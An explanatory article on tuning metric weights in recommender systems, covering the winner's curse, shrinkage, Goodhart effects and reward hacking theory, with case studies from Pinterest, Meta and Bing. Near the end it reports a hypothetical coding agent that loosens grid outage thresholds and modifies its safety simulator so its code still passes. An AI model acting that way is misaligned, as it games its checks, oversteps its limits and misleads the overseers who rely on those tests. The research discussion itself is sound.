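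A second experiment used different values of α for different groups of users. For the least active group, the predicted changes in saves were +4.87%, +3.12% and +0.70%, and the online changes were +1.70%, −1.42% and −2.44%. The predicted and online changes had a correlation of 0.93, but two of the three predictions had the wrong sign.

Choosing the weights separately for each request seems to matter. When Zhou and colleagues fixed the weights at the averages the adaptive system had chosen, saves fell by 0.24%, whereas the adaptive system increased them by 0.12%. However, the system considers only what happens after a single request, so it can't learn that a choice harms retention months later. Its single adjustable parameter can also balance only two goals.

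Google's SmartChoices, a tool that lets engineers replace hand-written rules with learned policies, also lets teams change the weights after training. According to *SmartChoices* (Golovin, Donahue and colleagues, 2023), the tool can maintain a separate policy for each trade-off. A team deciding when to send notifications can then compare these policies in an A/B test on daily active users, a metric the team couldn't attribute to any single notification.

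### Learning the weights from the north star

Jeunen and colleagues automated that last choice for two short-video platforms. They treated each set of ranking weights as an action and looked for the one that improves the north star metric most. The platforms' existing weights came from a search for the strongest correlation with retention, followed by several rounds of manual tuning.

1. Randomise the weights on nine predicted behaviours, such as likes and shares, for 4.5 million users over three weeks.
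2. Estimate the reward for any new set of weights from the users whose random weights were close to it, giving more influence to the closest.
3. Subtract a margin for uncertainty, and choose the weights for which this lower bound is highest.
4. Test them against the existing weights.

In the second step, using only users with almost identical weights leaves too few for a precise estimate, but including users with quite different weights makes the estimate less relevant to the new weights. The third step makes the search pessimistic, so it doesn't choose a set of weights just because they did very well among a handful of users.

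To randomise the weights, Jeunen and colleagues recommend a normal distribution, which produces more combinations close to the current one than a uniform distribution does. If a company draws each of nine weights uniformly from a range around its current value, only 0.8⁹, or about 13%, of the draws have every weight within the middle 80% of its range. Most of the data then comes from combinations with at least one extreme weight.

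Retention turned out to be far too noisy to use as the reward. The margin of error on one estimate extended to a 300% increase, which no change to a recommender could achieve. They instead used a learned metric of the kind that Jeunen and Ustimenko built from past A/B tests. These are the 95% intervals from the two online tests, which lasted 14 days each:

| Metric | Platform A, 6.4 million users | Platform B, 10 million users |
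|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Retention | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |

The new weights improved the reward on both platforms, but retention clearly improved only on B, where each feed had its own weights. The tests measured retention as use of the app the next day, so they don't show whether people were still using it months later. The method finds good weights for whatever reward it is given, but the company still has to choose that reward.

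### Why searches favour lucky policies

The winner's curse gets worse as a company compares more candidates. Smith and Winkler (2006) described the problem for decisions in general in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average.

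Suppose a company tests 20 policies that are all as good as its current one, and the standard error of each estimate is 0.1 percentage points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will appear about 0.19 points better than the current policy, even though launching it would bring no improvement. There is a 40% chance that at least one policy will look significantly better at the usual 5% level. With 100 policies, the winner's average apparent gain rises to 0.25 points.

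Noise alone can create an apparent Pareto front. If 20 policies are identical on two metrics and the errors are unrelated, an average of 3.6 of them will appear to be non-dominated. With three metrics, the average is about seven. A plot of the two-metric case will look like a real trade-off, because among non-dominated points, any point that is better on one metric is worse on the other. But the true front is a single point, and the apparent front lies beyond it.

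The true values of real policies differ, and Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulations confirms that the expected disappointment shrinks as those differences grow.

In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish between overestimating the winner and choosing the wrong one. In the example with 20 equal policies, the company overestimates the winner but loses nothing by choosing it, unless switching is costly. In their simulations, picking the option with the highest estimate was the best way to avoid an inferior one.

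Picking the highest estimate is much riskier when some estimates are noisier than others. If ten of the 20 equal policies had a standard error of 0.3 and the rest 0.1, the policy with the highest estimate would usually be one of the noisier ten. Off-policy evaluation creates this problem because its estimates are noisiest for policies that behave least like the old system, so a search that compares only the estimates will favour those policies.

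#### Fresh tests and shrinkage

The most dependable remedy is to test the winner again on new users. Those users had no influence on the choice, so the new estimate is unbiased. In the example, it would be zero on average. But Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues at Meta consider it prohibitively expensive to repeat experiments on a large scale (*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, 2026).

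A company can instead split its existing data, as Netflix did to compare launch rules. Berman and colleagues found that splitting the data and then swapping the roles of the two parts gave the least bias when the options were similar, but uncorrected estimates did best when the differences were large. Corrections also tend to make an estimate more variable, which can leave a company unsure whether a good policy beats the current one.

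Shrinkage reduces each estimate according to how noisy it is:

adjusted effect = estimate × τ² / (τ² + s²)

where s is the standard error of the estimate and τ is the typical size of true effects in past experiments. This version assumes that true effects are centred on zero. Suppose τ is 0.1, and policy X has an estimated effect of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.3, while policy Y has an estimated effect of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.1. The adjusted effects are 0.03 for X and 0.075 for Y, so Y is the better choice. If all the standard errors were the same, shrinkage would lower the estimates without changing their order.

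Shrinkage can also make a rare large success look small. An estimate of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.3 would fall to 0.10, even though luck is unlikely to explain a result that far from zero. Mudd and colleagues propose a method that shrinks large estimates less and would reduce this one only to about 0.74. But it protects less against ordinary luck, so X would keep an adjusted effect of about 0.065 and almost tie with Y.

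#### Allowing for noise during the search

Noise does more damage when a search runs for several rounds, because a lucky result also affects what the company tests next. Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2021), in *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement*, simulated a search in which the standard deviation of the noise was 5% of each metric's range. The ordinary hypervolume method treated lucky results as part of the front and chose later tests to improve on them. It ended up with similar policies that covered little of the true front.

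Their alternative uses the surrogate to generate many plausible versions of the true results. For each version, it calculates the front and how much a new setting would improve it, then averages the improvements. A lucky result is on the front in only some of the versions, so it has less influence. This method found a well-spread front despite the noise. Daulton and colleagues found that allowing for noise helped substantially, although some earlier researchers had concluded that it was best to ignore it in such searches.

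### Choosing one policy from the front

Even with a perfectly measured front, someone still has to decide whose interests should count and how much. In the notification example, moving from B to D brings 0.2 more visits per user each week but also five more interruptions. The company benefits from the visits, while the users put up with the interruptions.

Averages can hide part of this judgement. In Pinterest's second experiment, the setting with the most weight on related views increased saves by 1.90% among casual users but reduced them by 2.44% among the least active. Looking only at the total implicitly weights each group by how much it uses the product.

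#### Exchange rates in money

Stating an exchange rate in money is easiest when the company bears the cost itself. The Meta team gave up a little of a product metric for a 50% saving in resources when servers were scarce. The same trade could be bad when servers are plentiful, so a team that makes such a choice should record the reason and review it later. Markov and colleagues also describe a project that needed no exchange rate, because it cut the cost of login text messages by 5% with no apparent effect on engagement.

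If a company has already tuned a policy by hand, it can work backwards to the exchange rate that the policy implies. Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to bid and rank together in recommendation systems*, did this for Facebook's home feed, where features such as friend requests and suggested groups bid for space from budgets in dollars. Their reward for winning a space was

value per engagement × engagements gained − bid

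and there was a separate reward for losing. They took a simple policy with two parameters that engineers had already tuned in online experiments. If those settings were the best available, a small change to either parameter shouldn't increase the expected reward. That gives two equations, which they solved for the value per engagement and the reward for losing. To see the logic with invented numbers, suppose the engineers stopped raising bids when another $1,000 would have brought in 5,000 more group members. They were implicitly valuing each one at about $0.20.

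Ji and colleagues then trained a much more flexible policy on this reward. In A/B tests against the hand-tuned systems, it increased the number of groups people joined by 14.7% and accepted friend requests by 7.0%, and added about a million daily active users. The gains come from the whole system, so we can't tell how much the inferred exchange rates contributed. Working backwards also preserves any mistake in the original priorities. If engineers had tuned the old policy to get people to join groups they soon ignored, the new policy would get people to join even more of them.

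#### Weights or limits

In SmartChoices, a team can set a limit instead of a weight, for example by asking for the best results achievable with at most 95% of the default policy's computing power. The software then searches for the weights that give the highest expected reward within that limit.

A weight and a limit can select the same policy today but different ones after conditions change. Take the earlier example in which spending c thousand dollars on messages brings in √c thousand extra users. A company that values each user at $4 will spend $4,000 and gain 2,000 users, and so will a company with a budget of $4,000. Now suppose the price of messages doubles:

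| Rule | Spending | Extra users | Cost of the last extra user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value each user at $4 | $2,000 | 1,000 | $4.00 |
| Spend at most $4,000 | $4,000 | about 1,410 | about $5.66 |

The weight keeps the exchange rate constant and lets spending fall, whereas the limit keeps spending constant even though the company now pays more for the last users than it had thought they were worth. Golovin and colleagues report that even teams with flexible limits prefer to specify limits, because the system's behaviour is then easier to reason about. A limit also makes sense when damage rises sharply past some point, as when a page becomes so slow that people leave. For a cost that adds up steadily, such as message fees, a weight usually gives better value.

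SmartChoices applies limits to averages and learns the costs as it goes, so it can exceed a limit during training. Golovin and colleagues say it isn't meant for high-stakes individual decisions, such as choosing medical treatments.

The winner's curse also affects limits. Suppose 20 policies all exceed the limit on a guardrail metric by 0.1 points, and the standard error of each estimate is 0.1. About three will appear to comply, and a search that keeps every policy with an acceptable estimate will keep those three. It is therefore safer to require estimates to be below the limit by some margin.

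#### Asking decision-makers to compare outcomes

Managers often can't say how many visits a notification is worth, but they may be able to say which of two outcomes they prefer. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) uses such comparisons to guide a search.

Suppose a manager prefers policy B to policy D, so she thinks 0.2 extra visits don't justify five extra notifications. If her exchange rate is constant, it must be at least 0.04 visits per notification. If she also prefers B to A, it can be at most 0.2. We could next ask her to compare B with an imaginary policy that gets 4.2 visits from ten notifications. Her answer will show whether the rate is above or below 0.12, which halves the range.

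The real method fits a second surrogate model to the answers instead of assuming a constant exchange rate. This model predicts how much the decision-maker values each combination of metrics, and it allows for inconsistent answers when two outcomes are almost equally good. The company alternates between asking questions and running A/B tests. The questions can involve hypothetical outcomes, so the decision-maker can answer the next one without waiting weeks for a test to finish. The most useful questions compare outcomes that are achievable and likely to be among the best.

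In simulations that included a vehicle design problem, this worked significantly better than searching for the entire front, because it spent fewer tests on policies that the decision-maker would never choose. *One Step Preference Elicitation in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Ungredda, Marchi and colleagues, 2021) describes a shorter procedure. The decision-maker picks a point on a predicted front once, shortly before the search ends, and the search uses the remaining budget to look for something even better. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses written comments, which a language model converts into preferences for the search. This did especially well when there was little feedback to learn from.

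All these methods learn the preferences of whoever answers the questions. If only the growth team answers, the search will find the policy that the growth team likes best.

#### The confirming test

Before launching the chosen policy, the company should test it on new users and check its guardrails as well as its main metrics. If the search ignored the guardrails, its winner may fail this test, and the company then has to start again. *Adaptive Multi-Objective Optimization for Primary and Guardrail Criteria*, by Mason and McQueen at Amazon, proposes searching for the candidate most likely to pass every criterion in the final test.

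They score each candidate on its weakest metric, using its expected margin over that metric's threshold relative to the noise. A candidate with a very large revenue gain that may fail a guardrail therefore ranks below one that should pass both tests comfortably. The search runs in rounds, and the worse half of the candidates drops out after each. With 16 candidates and 1.6 million users, there would be four rounds of 400,000 users. If we ignore the control group and split users equally among the remaining candidates, each would get 25,000 users in the first round and 200,000 in the last, so the candidates that last longest are measured most precisely.

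Mason and McQueen prove that the probability of picking the wrong candidate falls exponentially as the number of users grows, but they don't report any experiments. Their method favours the candidate most likely to pass, which may not be the most valuable one. For example, it can choose a small, safe improvement over a much larger one with a slightly higher risk of failing a guardrail.

A fresh test corrects for luck in the search, but it can't reveal harm that none of its metrics measure.

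## Why a proxy that passed its tests can fail when optimised hard

Suppose a feed can show any share x of sensational items, from 0 to 1, and that clicks are 10x and value to users is 10x − 10x². People enjoy a few sensational items, but each extra one crowds out something better. Raising x from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 1 to clicks and 0.7 to value. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 also adds 1 to clicks but reduces value by 0.7.

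Suppose the company shows a share of 0.1, and its past experiments varied the share evenly between 0.05 and 0.15. Without measurement noise, clicks and value have a correlation above 0.999 across those experiments, so clicks would pass as a proxy under any method that fits weights to past experiments. A system that maximises clicks will then raise the share to 1, which lowers value from 0.9 to 0. Value would have peaked at 2.5 with a share of 0.5. If the experiments had covered the whole range from 0 to 1 evenly, the correlation would have been zero.

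Raising x past 0.5 is over-optimisation, which means optimising a proxy past the point where further gains reduce the goal. The experiments measured the relationship correctly, but only for the shares they covered.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four kinds, which often occur together but have different remedies.

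### Selecting for error

The simplest kind, which they call regressional, occurs whenever a proxy equals the goal plus some error. An option with a very high proxy score probably has a high true value, but it probably also has a large positive error. If both are normally distributed around zero and unrelated to each other, then

expected goal = proxy score × σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_E²)

where σ_G² is the variance of the true values and σ_E² is the variance of the errors. If the variances are equal, a policy that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, so the company gets half the gain it expected.

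Shrinkage for the winner's curse uses the same fraction, but a test on new users can't remove this error because it comes from the metric itself. If a misleading headline gets clicks from almost everyone, almost all of ten million new users will click on it too.

This kind of error makes a company too optimistic, but it doesn't make optimisation harmful. If the true value and the error each have a variance of 1, the option with the highest proxy score has an expected true value of 1.09 when the company chooses from 10 options, 1.77 from 100 and 2.29 from 1,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it apparently the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian estimates correct for it. A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, expresses doubt that Goodhart's original law was about this kind of error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it the most fundamental kind because no inexact metric can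 avoid it.

#### Heavy-tailed error

The reassuring result depends on the error being normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends critically on how common very large errors are (the tail of the error's distribution). The table compares normal error with error from a Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has far more extreme values. The true values are standard normal in both cases.

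| Proxy score | Expected goal, normal error | Expected goal, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.10 |

With normal error, a true value of 20 and an error of 20 are each so improbable that the most likely way to score 20 is a true value of 10 plus an error of 10. With heavy-tailed error, a score of 20 almost always comes from an ordinary option with an enormous error. In that case, the expected true value peaks at a score between 2 and 3, then falls back towards zero, the average value of an option picked at random. In a product, the enormous error might be a bug that counts one autoplayed video as a hundred plays.

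El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign case. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises these results. Optimisation remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the proxy's error, but the outcome gets worse as the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's. In the worst case, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. The proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

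Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance which case applies, because nobody can write the true goal as a formula. They conclude that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. This goes further than the theorems, since being unable to rule out heavy tails doesn't show that they exist. But past experiments can't rule them out. If one option in 10,000 has an enormous error, 300 experiments have only about a 3% chance of including at least one such option.

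### Leaving the tested range

The feed is an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call an extremal effect. The proxy takes a value so extreme that the relationship observed under ordinary conditions no longer holds.

This can happen because the company fitted too simple a formula. In the feed, a straight line fits well at x = 0.1, where the term 10x² subtracts only 0.1, but at x = 1 the term subtracts 10. It can also happen because the relationship changes at some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Similarly, users might tolerate up to eight notifications a week but switch them all off if they get more. Data on people who received between two and six would show only the benefits of sending more.

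*Embedded Agency* compares regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation, and warns that extremal effects often appear with little or no notice. Another 300 experiments near x = 0.1 would make the estimate of the slope there more precise, but would reveal almost nothing about x = 0.9. Shrinking every estimate by the same proportion doesn't help either, because the most extreme option still ranks first.

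### Raising a metric that does not cause the goal

A metric often correlates with the goal for reasons that disappear when a company acts on the metric, as in the earlier example of free time and video watching. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a causal effect, and they distinguish selecting from intervening. A company that selects people who already watch a lot will find loyal users, but one that intervenes to make people watch more may not create any.

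They describe three ways in which an intervention can break the relationship:

- Changing a shared cause. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, students may do better on two different tests, but the scores will then be less closely related, so further training of this kind may achieve less.
- Changing a step between the goal and the metric. Suppose satisfied users tend to go back to the home page to look for something else. If the app sends everyone there after each video, home-page visits rise and no longer indicate satisfaction.
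- Changing the metric directly, as when a teacher alters grades or an app starts counting autoplayed videos as deliberate plays.

A proxy can fail even when its designers understand the system perfectly, because optimising it can change the system. For example, someone may have an accurate model of wind speeds, but building many windmills in one area changes the wind there. Similarly, Maier and colleagues point out that recommenders' suggestions change what users do over time. A proxy fitted to last year's logs describes people who had seen last year's recommendations, so it may not hold when the recommendations change.

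### People who adapt to the measure

The remaining kind, adversarial effects, comes from people with goals of their own. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts how the authorities in colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails to reduce the number of rats. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

In a feed, creators and advertisers adapt to the ranking formula. If the formula gives a large weight to replies, creators will learn to end their posts with questions that are easy to answer. Replies will increase, but a reply will be a weaker sign of interest than it was when the company set the weight.

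An ordinary A/B test is bad at detecting how creators adapt to a new ranking. When 1% of users get the new ranking, creators have little reason to change their posts, and any changes they do make also appear in the control group's feed. Most of the adaptation happens after the launch.

Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a subtler strategy, in which someone attaches their own goal to the metric's error. Suppose a publisher puts promotions only in posts with misleading headlines. The promotions may be rare across all posts, but a feed that selects for clicks also selects for misleading headlines, so users see many promotions even though the publisher hasn't changed how the feed works.

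### Metrics left out of the reward

A reward can also fail because it omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a model in which the world has several attributes and people's utility increases with each of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all be high at once. The reward is fixed and depends on only some of the attributes, and the system keeps increasing it as far as possible.

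Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality because well-being is extremely hard to measure. The table uses an invented starting point and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero:

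| | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Best for users | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest reward | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility improves at first, then falls well below its starting level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase the reward.

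Their main theorem is that utility eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. Any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns to each attribute, with some technical assumptions, satisfy the first condition. The loss in the table is limited because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero, so the second condition isn't met.

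The theorem also assumes that every attribute competes for the same resources. This is plausible for diversity and engagement, which compete for space in the feed. But an attribute like the readability of the text, which doesn't use up anything the rewarded attributes depend on, won't necessarily get worse when the reward leaves it out.

The problem also occurs outside feeds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward as a lossy compression of what people want, which gives the same score to behaviours that people would value very differently. If two behaviours get the same score, training can't favour the better one, and it will favour the worse one if that is easier to learn.

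### What a Pareto search cannot find

Trying more weights doesn't help with a missing metric. Suppose the company in the example treats revenue and engagement quality as separate metrics and finds the entire Pareto front. The front is a quarter of a circle, where the squares of the two metrics add up to 100. Every point on it uses all the resources, so diversity and well-being are always zero. Utility ranges from 10 at the ends of the front to 14.1 in the middle.

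Every policy on this front is therefore worse for users than the starting policy, whose utility was 18.8. The starting policy isn't on the front because others do better on both revenue and quality. The best policy, with all four attributes at 5, isn't on the front either. A search would discard both as dominated, and no positive weights on the two metrics would lead it to select either one.

A policy is non-dominated only on the metrics the search includes. Adding a metric changes which policies are on the front, rather than just moving the choice along it as new weights do. If the company adds diversity and weights the three metrics equally, utility rises to 17.3. This is higher than for any policy on the old front but still lower than at the start, because well-being is zero. Manheim and Garrabrant analyse a single metric for simplicity and note that using several leads to similar dynamics.

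Deleting dominated policies is safe if the unmeasured attributes are the same under every policy, or if they improve together with the measured ones. It is riskier when two policies behave very differently. If one policy beats another on every metric by showing users three times as many notifications, someone should look at what those users experience before deleting the other policy.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

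It would be useful to know that a proxy can never mislead an optimiser. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict definition. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and goal(π) > goal(π′)

so that switching from π to π′ improves the proxy but harms the goal. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

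Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen can never make a worse set of rooms earn more than a better one.

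The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time earns only 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the available policies include all randomised ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the goal does or give them all the same score. Restricting the comparison to policies that score close to the maximum doesn't avoid the problem. But a finite set of policies always has some unhackable proxy that neither ranks them exactly as the goal does nor scores them all the same. The proofs assume finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action.

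The definition is so strict that almost no practical reward meets it. Even if the goal were a weighted sum of the same metrics, a small error in their relative weights would usually reverse the order of some pair of nearly equal policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. They also cite experiments in which deliberately imperfect rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

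A looser definition, by Laidlaw and colleagues, appears in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). It covers proxies that correlate with the goal under a reference policy, such as the company's current system. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it is worse for the goal than the reference policy. Three versions of the feed show the difference this makes:

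| Value to users | Value at x = 0.1 | Highest value | Value at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x − 10x² | 0.90 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 10x − 8x² | 0.92 | 3.13 | 2.00 |
| 10x − 5x² | 0.95 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Maximising clicks sets x to 1 in each case. In the first feed, this leaves users worse off than before, so the proxy is hackable in the looser sense. In the second, it overshoots the best value of x but still improves on the current system, and in the third, x = 1 is the best value. At x = 0.1, the slopes of value are 8, 8.4 and 9, so the feeds would be hard to tell apart in small, noisy experiments.

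### The angle between reward and goal

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that over-optimisation can happen just because a policy runs into the limits of what is possible, even without noise, curved relationships or missing metrics.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation. Described this way, all the possible policies form a convex shape with flat sides. The proxy reward and the goal each correspond to a direction in which to move through this shape, and the angle between the two directions measures how much they disagree. If the angle is zero, the proxy and the goal rank all policies identically.

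Suppose a feed consists of videos, articles and filler. A video earns a reward of 2 and an article earns 1, but users value a video at 1 and an article at 2. Filler is worth nothing either way. The shares must add up to 1, so only the differences between the values matter, and we subtract the average from each list before finding the angle. The reward (2, 1, 0) becomes (1, 0, −1) and the goal (1, 2, 0) becomes (0, 1, −1), which gives an angle of 60°. If training always moves in the direction that increases the reward fastest, it takes this path:

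| | Videos | Articles | Filler | Reward | Value to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| No filler left | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

At first, videos replace filler, which raises both the reward and the value to users. Once the filler is gone, the path turns, because further videos have to replace articles. If users instead valued a video at 2 and an article at 1.5, the angle would be about 16° and value would keep rising, from 0.7 to 1.9 to 2.0.

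Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the angle is less than 90° and the starting policy isn't already at a limit, the goal improves until the path reaches its first limit. The path may turn several times after that, and the goal may start to fall at any turn, with a greater risk when the angle is larger. The reward also rises more slowly after each turn, so a slowdown could signal when to stop early.

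Researchers tested how often optimising a proxy harder eventually makes results on the true goal worse. They used simple simulated environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states, with randomly generated goals and proxies that differed from them by varying amounts. In 19.3% of experiments, results on the true goal peaked and then fell as optimisation increased. The effect was less severe when the system was trained to be more short-sighted. The 19.3% depends on how the environments, goals and proxies were generated, so it isn't an estimate of how often company metrics fail. But over-optimisation was neither rare nor inevitable in these environments, even though they had no human users to annoy or manipulate.

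### When the optimiser is extremely capable

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines what happens if a system is good enough to achieve almost anything its reward favours. In the paper's setting, the reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the system achieves them. The designer fixes the reward in advance, and the system then learns its environment well enough to find the policy with the highest expected reward.

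They compare the result with two baselines. A system that acts without any knowledge, for instance at random, is useless but leaves the world much as it was. A system that expertly maximises a reward unrelated to what people want may rearrange the world into something they would consider almost worthless. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels. To stay above the threshold, the reward must contain at least this much information about what people want:

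bits ≥ (1/p) · KL(V ‖ q)

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable system could bring about any particular outcome. V is the safety threshold, and q is close to the value achieved by maximising an unrelated reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probabilities are. If V is 0.5 and q is 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the reward needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. By comparison, ten weights stored as 32-bit numbers contain at most 320 bits.

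Marklund and colleagues think the reward would actually require a prohibitive amount of data, but this depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the reward would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes because most would turn out to be unattainable. With the less extreme numbers above, a company could easily store the minimum amount of data.

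The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. An extended version allows similar outcomes to be grouped and share a value, but the values of different groups must still be unrelated. Human preferences are more regular than that; for example, someone who dislikes ten notifications a day will probably dislike eleven.

Most product systems are also far less powerful than the one in the theorem. A policy that can only send or withhold notifications can annoy people, but it can't make large changes to the world. The argument is more relevant to agents with broad powers. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then modifies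 the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but there may be too many others to list in advance.

They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a little information is enough for some proxy to beat the uninformed baseline, provided the optimisation is weak enough. The result doesn't guarantee that a particular company's proxy will do so.

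### When weak optimisation helps

Companies rarely maximise anything completely, and weak optimisation of a decent proxy usually helps. Karwowski and colleagues' results support this, since performance on the goal fell from its peak in fewer than one in five of their experiments.

*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* argues, more pessimistically, that optimising a measure of success, even weakly, makes us more likely to miss the real target. But a company can miss the target and still be better off than if it hadn't optimised. In the example with equal normal variances, choosing the option with the highest proxy score out of 100 gives an expected true value of 1.77. That is less than the best option's expected value of about 2.51, but much more than the 0 expected from choosing at random.

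Weak optimisation can still do harm from the first step if the reward covers the wrong attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements in the reward also improve utility if the reward includes the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of resources. The system must also be efficient, meaning it reduces other attributes only to increase the reward. In their feed, increasing an attribute uses more resources the higher it already is. Revenue and engagement quality start at 3, while diversity and well-being start at 6.4, so rewarding the first two helps because they take fewer resources to increase.

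A product that has already spent years increasing engagement may be in the opposite position. If revenue and quality are at 7 while diversity and well-being are at 1, utility is 16, and any further increase in the reward immediately lowers utility. Past success with a proxy is therefore weak evidence that the next gain will help, so the company has to measure how a further increase affects the goal now.

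Many small steps can also add up to strong optimisation. Suppose the company raises the share of sensational items in the original feed from 0.1 to 1 in nine launches of 0.1 each. The first four increase value by 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the next five reduce it by 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. An experiment that measured value precisely would show a loss at the fifth launch, but one that measured only clicks would show the same gain at every launch.

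## What happened when products optimised their metrics

Weaker optimisation can help when a company has pushed a sound metric too hard, but the company has to replace a metric that was wrong from the start. Both problems have occurred in real products, and people still disagree about what went wrong in the best-known case, Facebook's.

### Bing's search bug

Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in an experiment that gave some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user by over 30%.

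Both numbers rose because the poor results led people to search again and click on adverts instead. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money until customers move to competitors. If a company launched every change that raised these two numbers, it would have a reason to make its search engine worse.

To find a better criterion, they split the number of queries into three parts:

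queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The number of users can't show whether a change to Bing is good, because the company decides how many users to put in each test group. A good change should usually reduce queries per session, but a fall can also mean that people gave up. Sessions per user became a key component of Bing's criterion for judging changes because satisfied people come back more often.

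Suppose 1,000 people each have ten sessions a month with two queries per session, which makes 20,000 queries. A bug that worsens the results and raises queries per session to 2.2 increases the total to 22,000. If the poor results eventually reduce sessions to eight a month per person, the total falls to 17,600, but a two-week experiment would probably end before that happened.

No optimiser was involved in this case. The number of queries is a reasonable measure of a search engine's success over several years, but it was the wrong measure for a short experiment, however small the change. Its replacement, sessions per user, also had a weakness, because it rarely moves in a short experiment. When Bing later tested new metrics against past experiments, it included some with bugs known to have harmed users, to catch any metric that scored the harm as an improvement. Dmitriev and Wu also filter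 out results that are too good to be true. If an experiment doubles revenue, they assume it was almost certainly set up wrongly.

A metric can even rise when nobody's behaviour has improved. In another Microsoft experiment, extra code ran whenever someone clicked on a search result. It slowed the site slightly, yet recorded clicks went up. Browsers report a click by sending a small request before they open the next page, and some of these requests get lost. The delay gave the requests more time to arrive, so Microsoft counted clicks it had previously missed. A system rewarded for recorded clicks could have learned to slow the site down.

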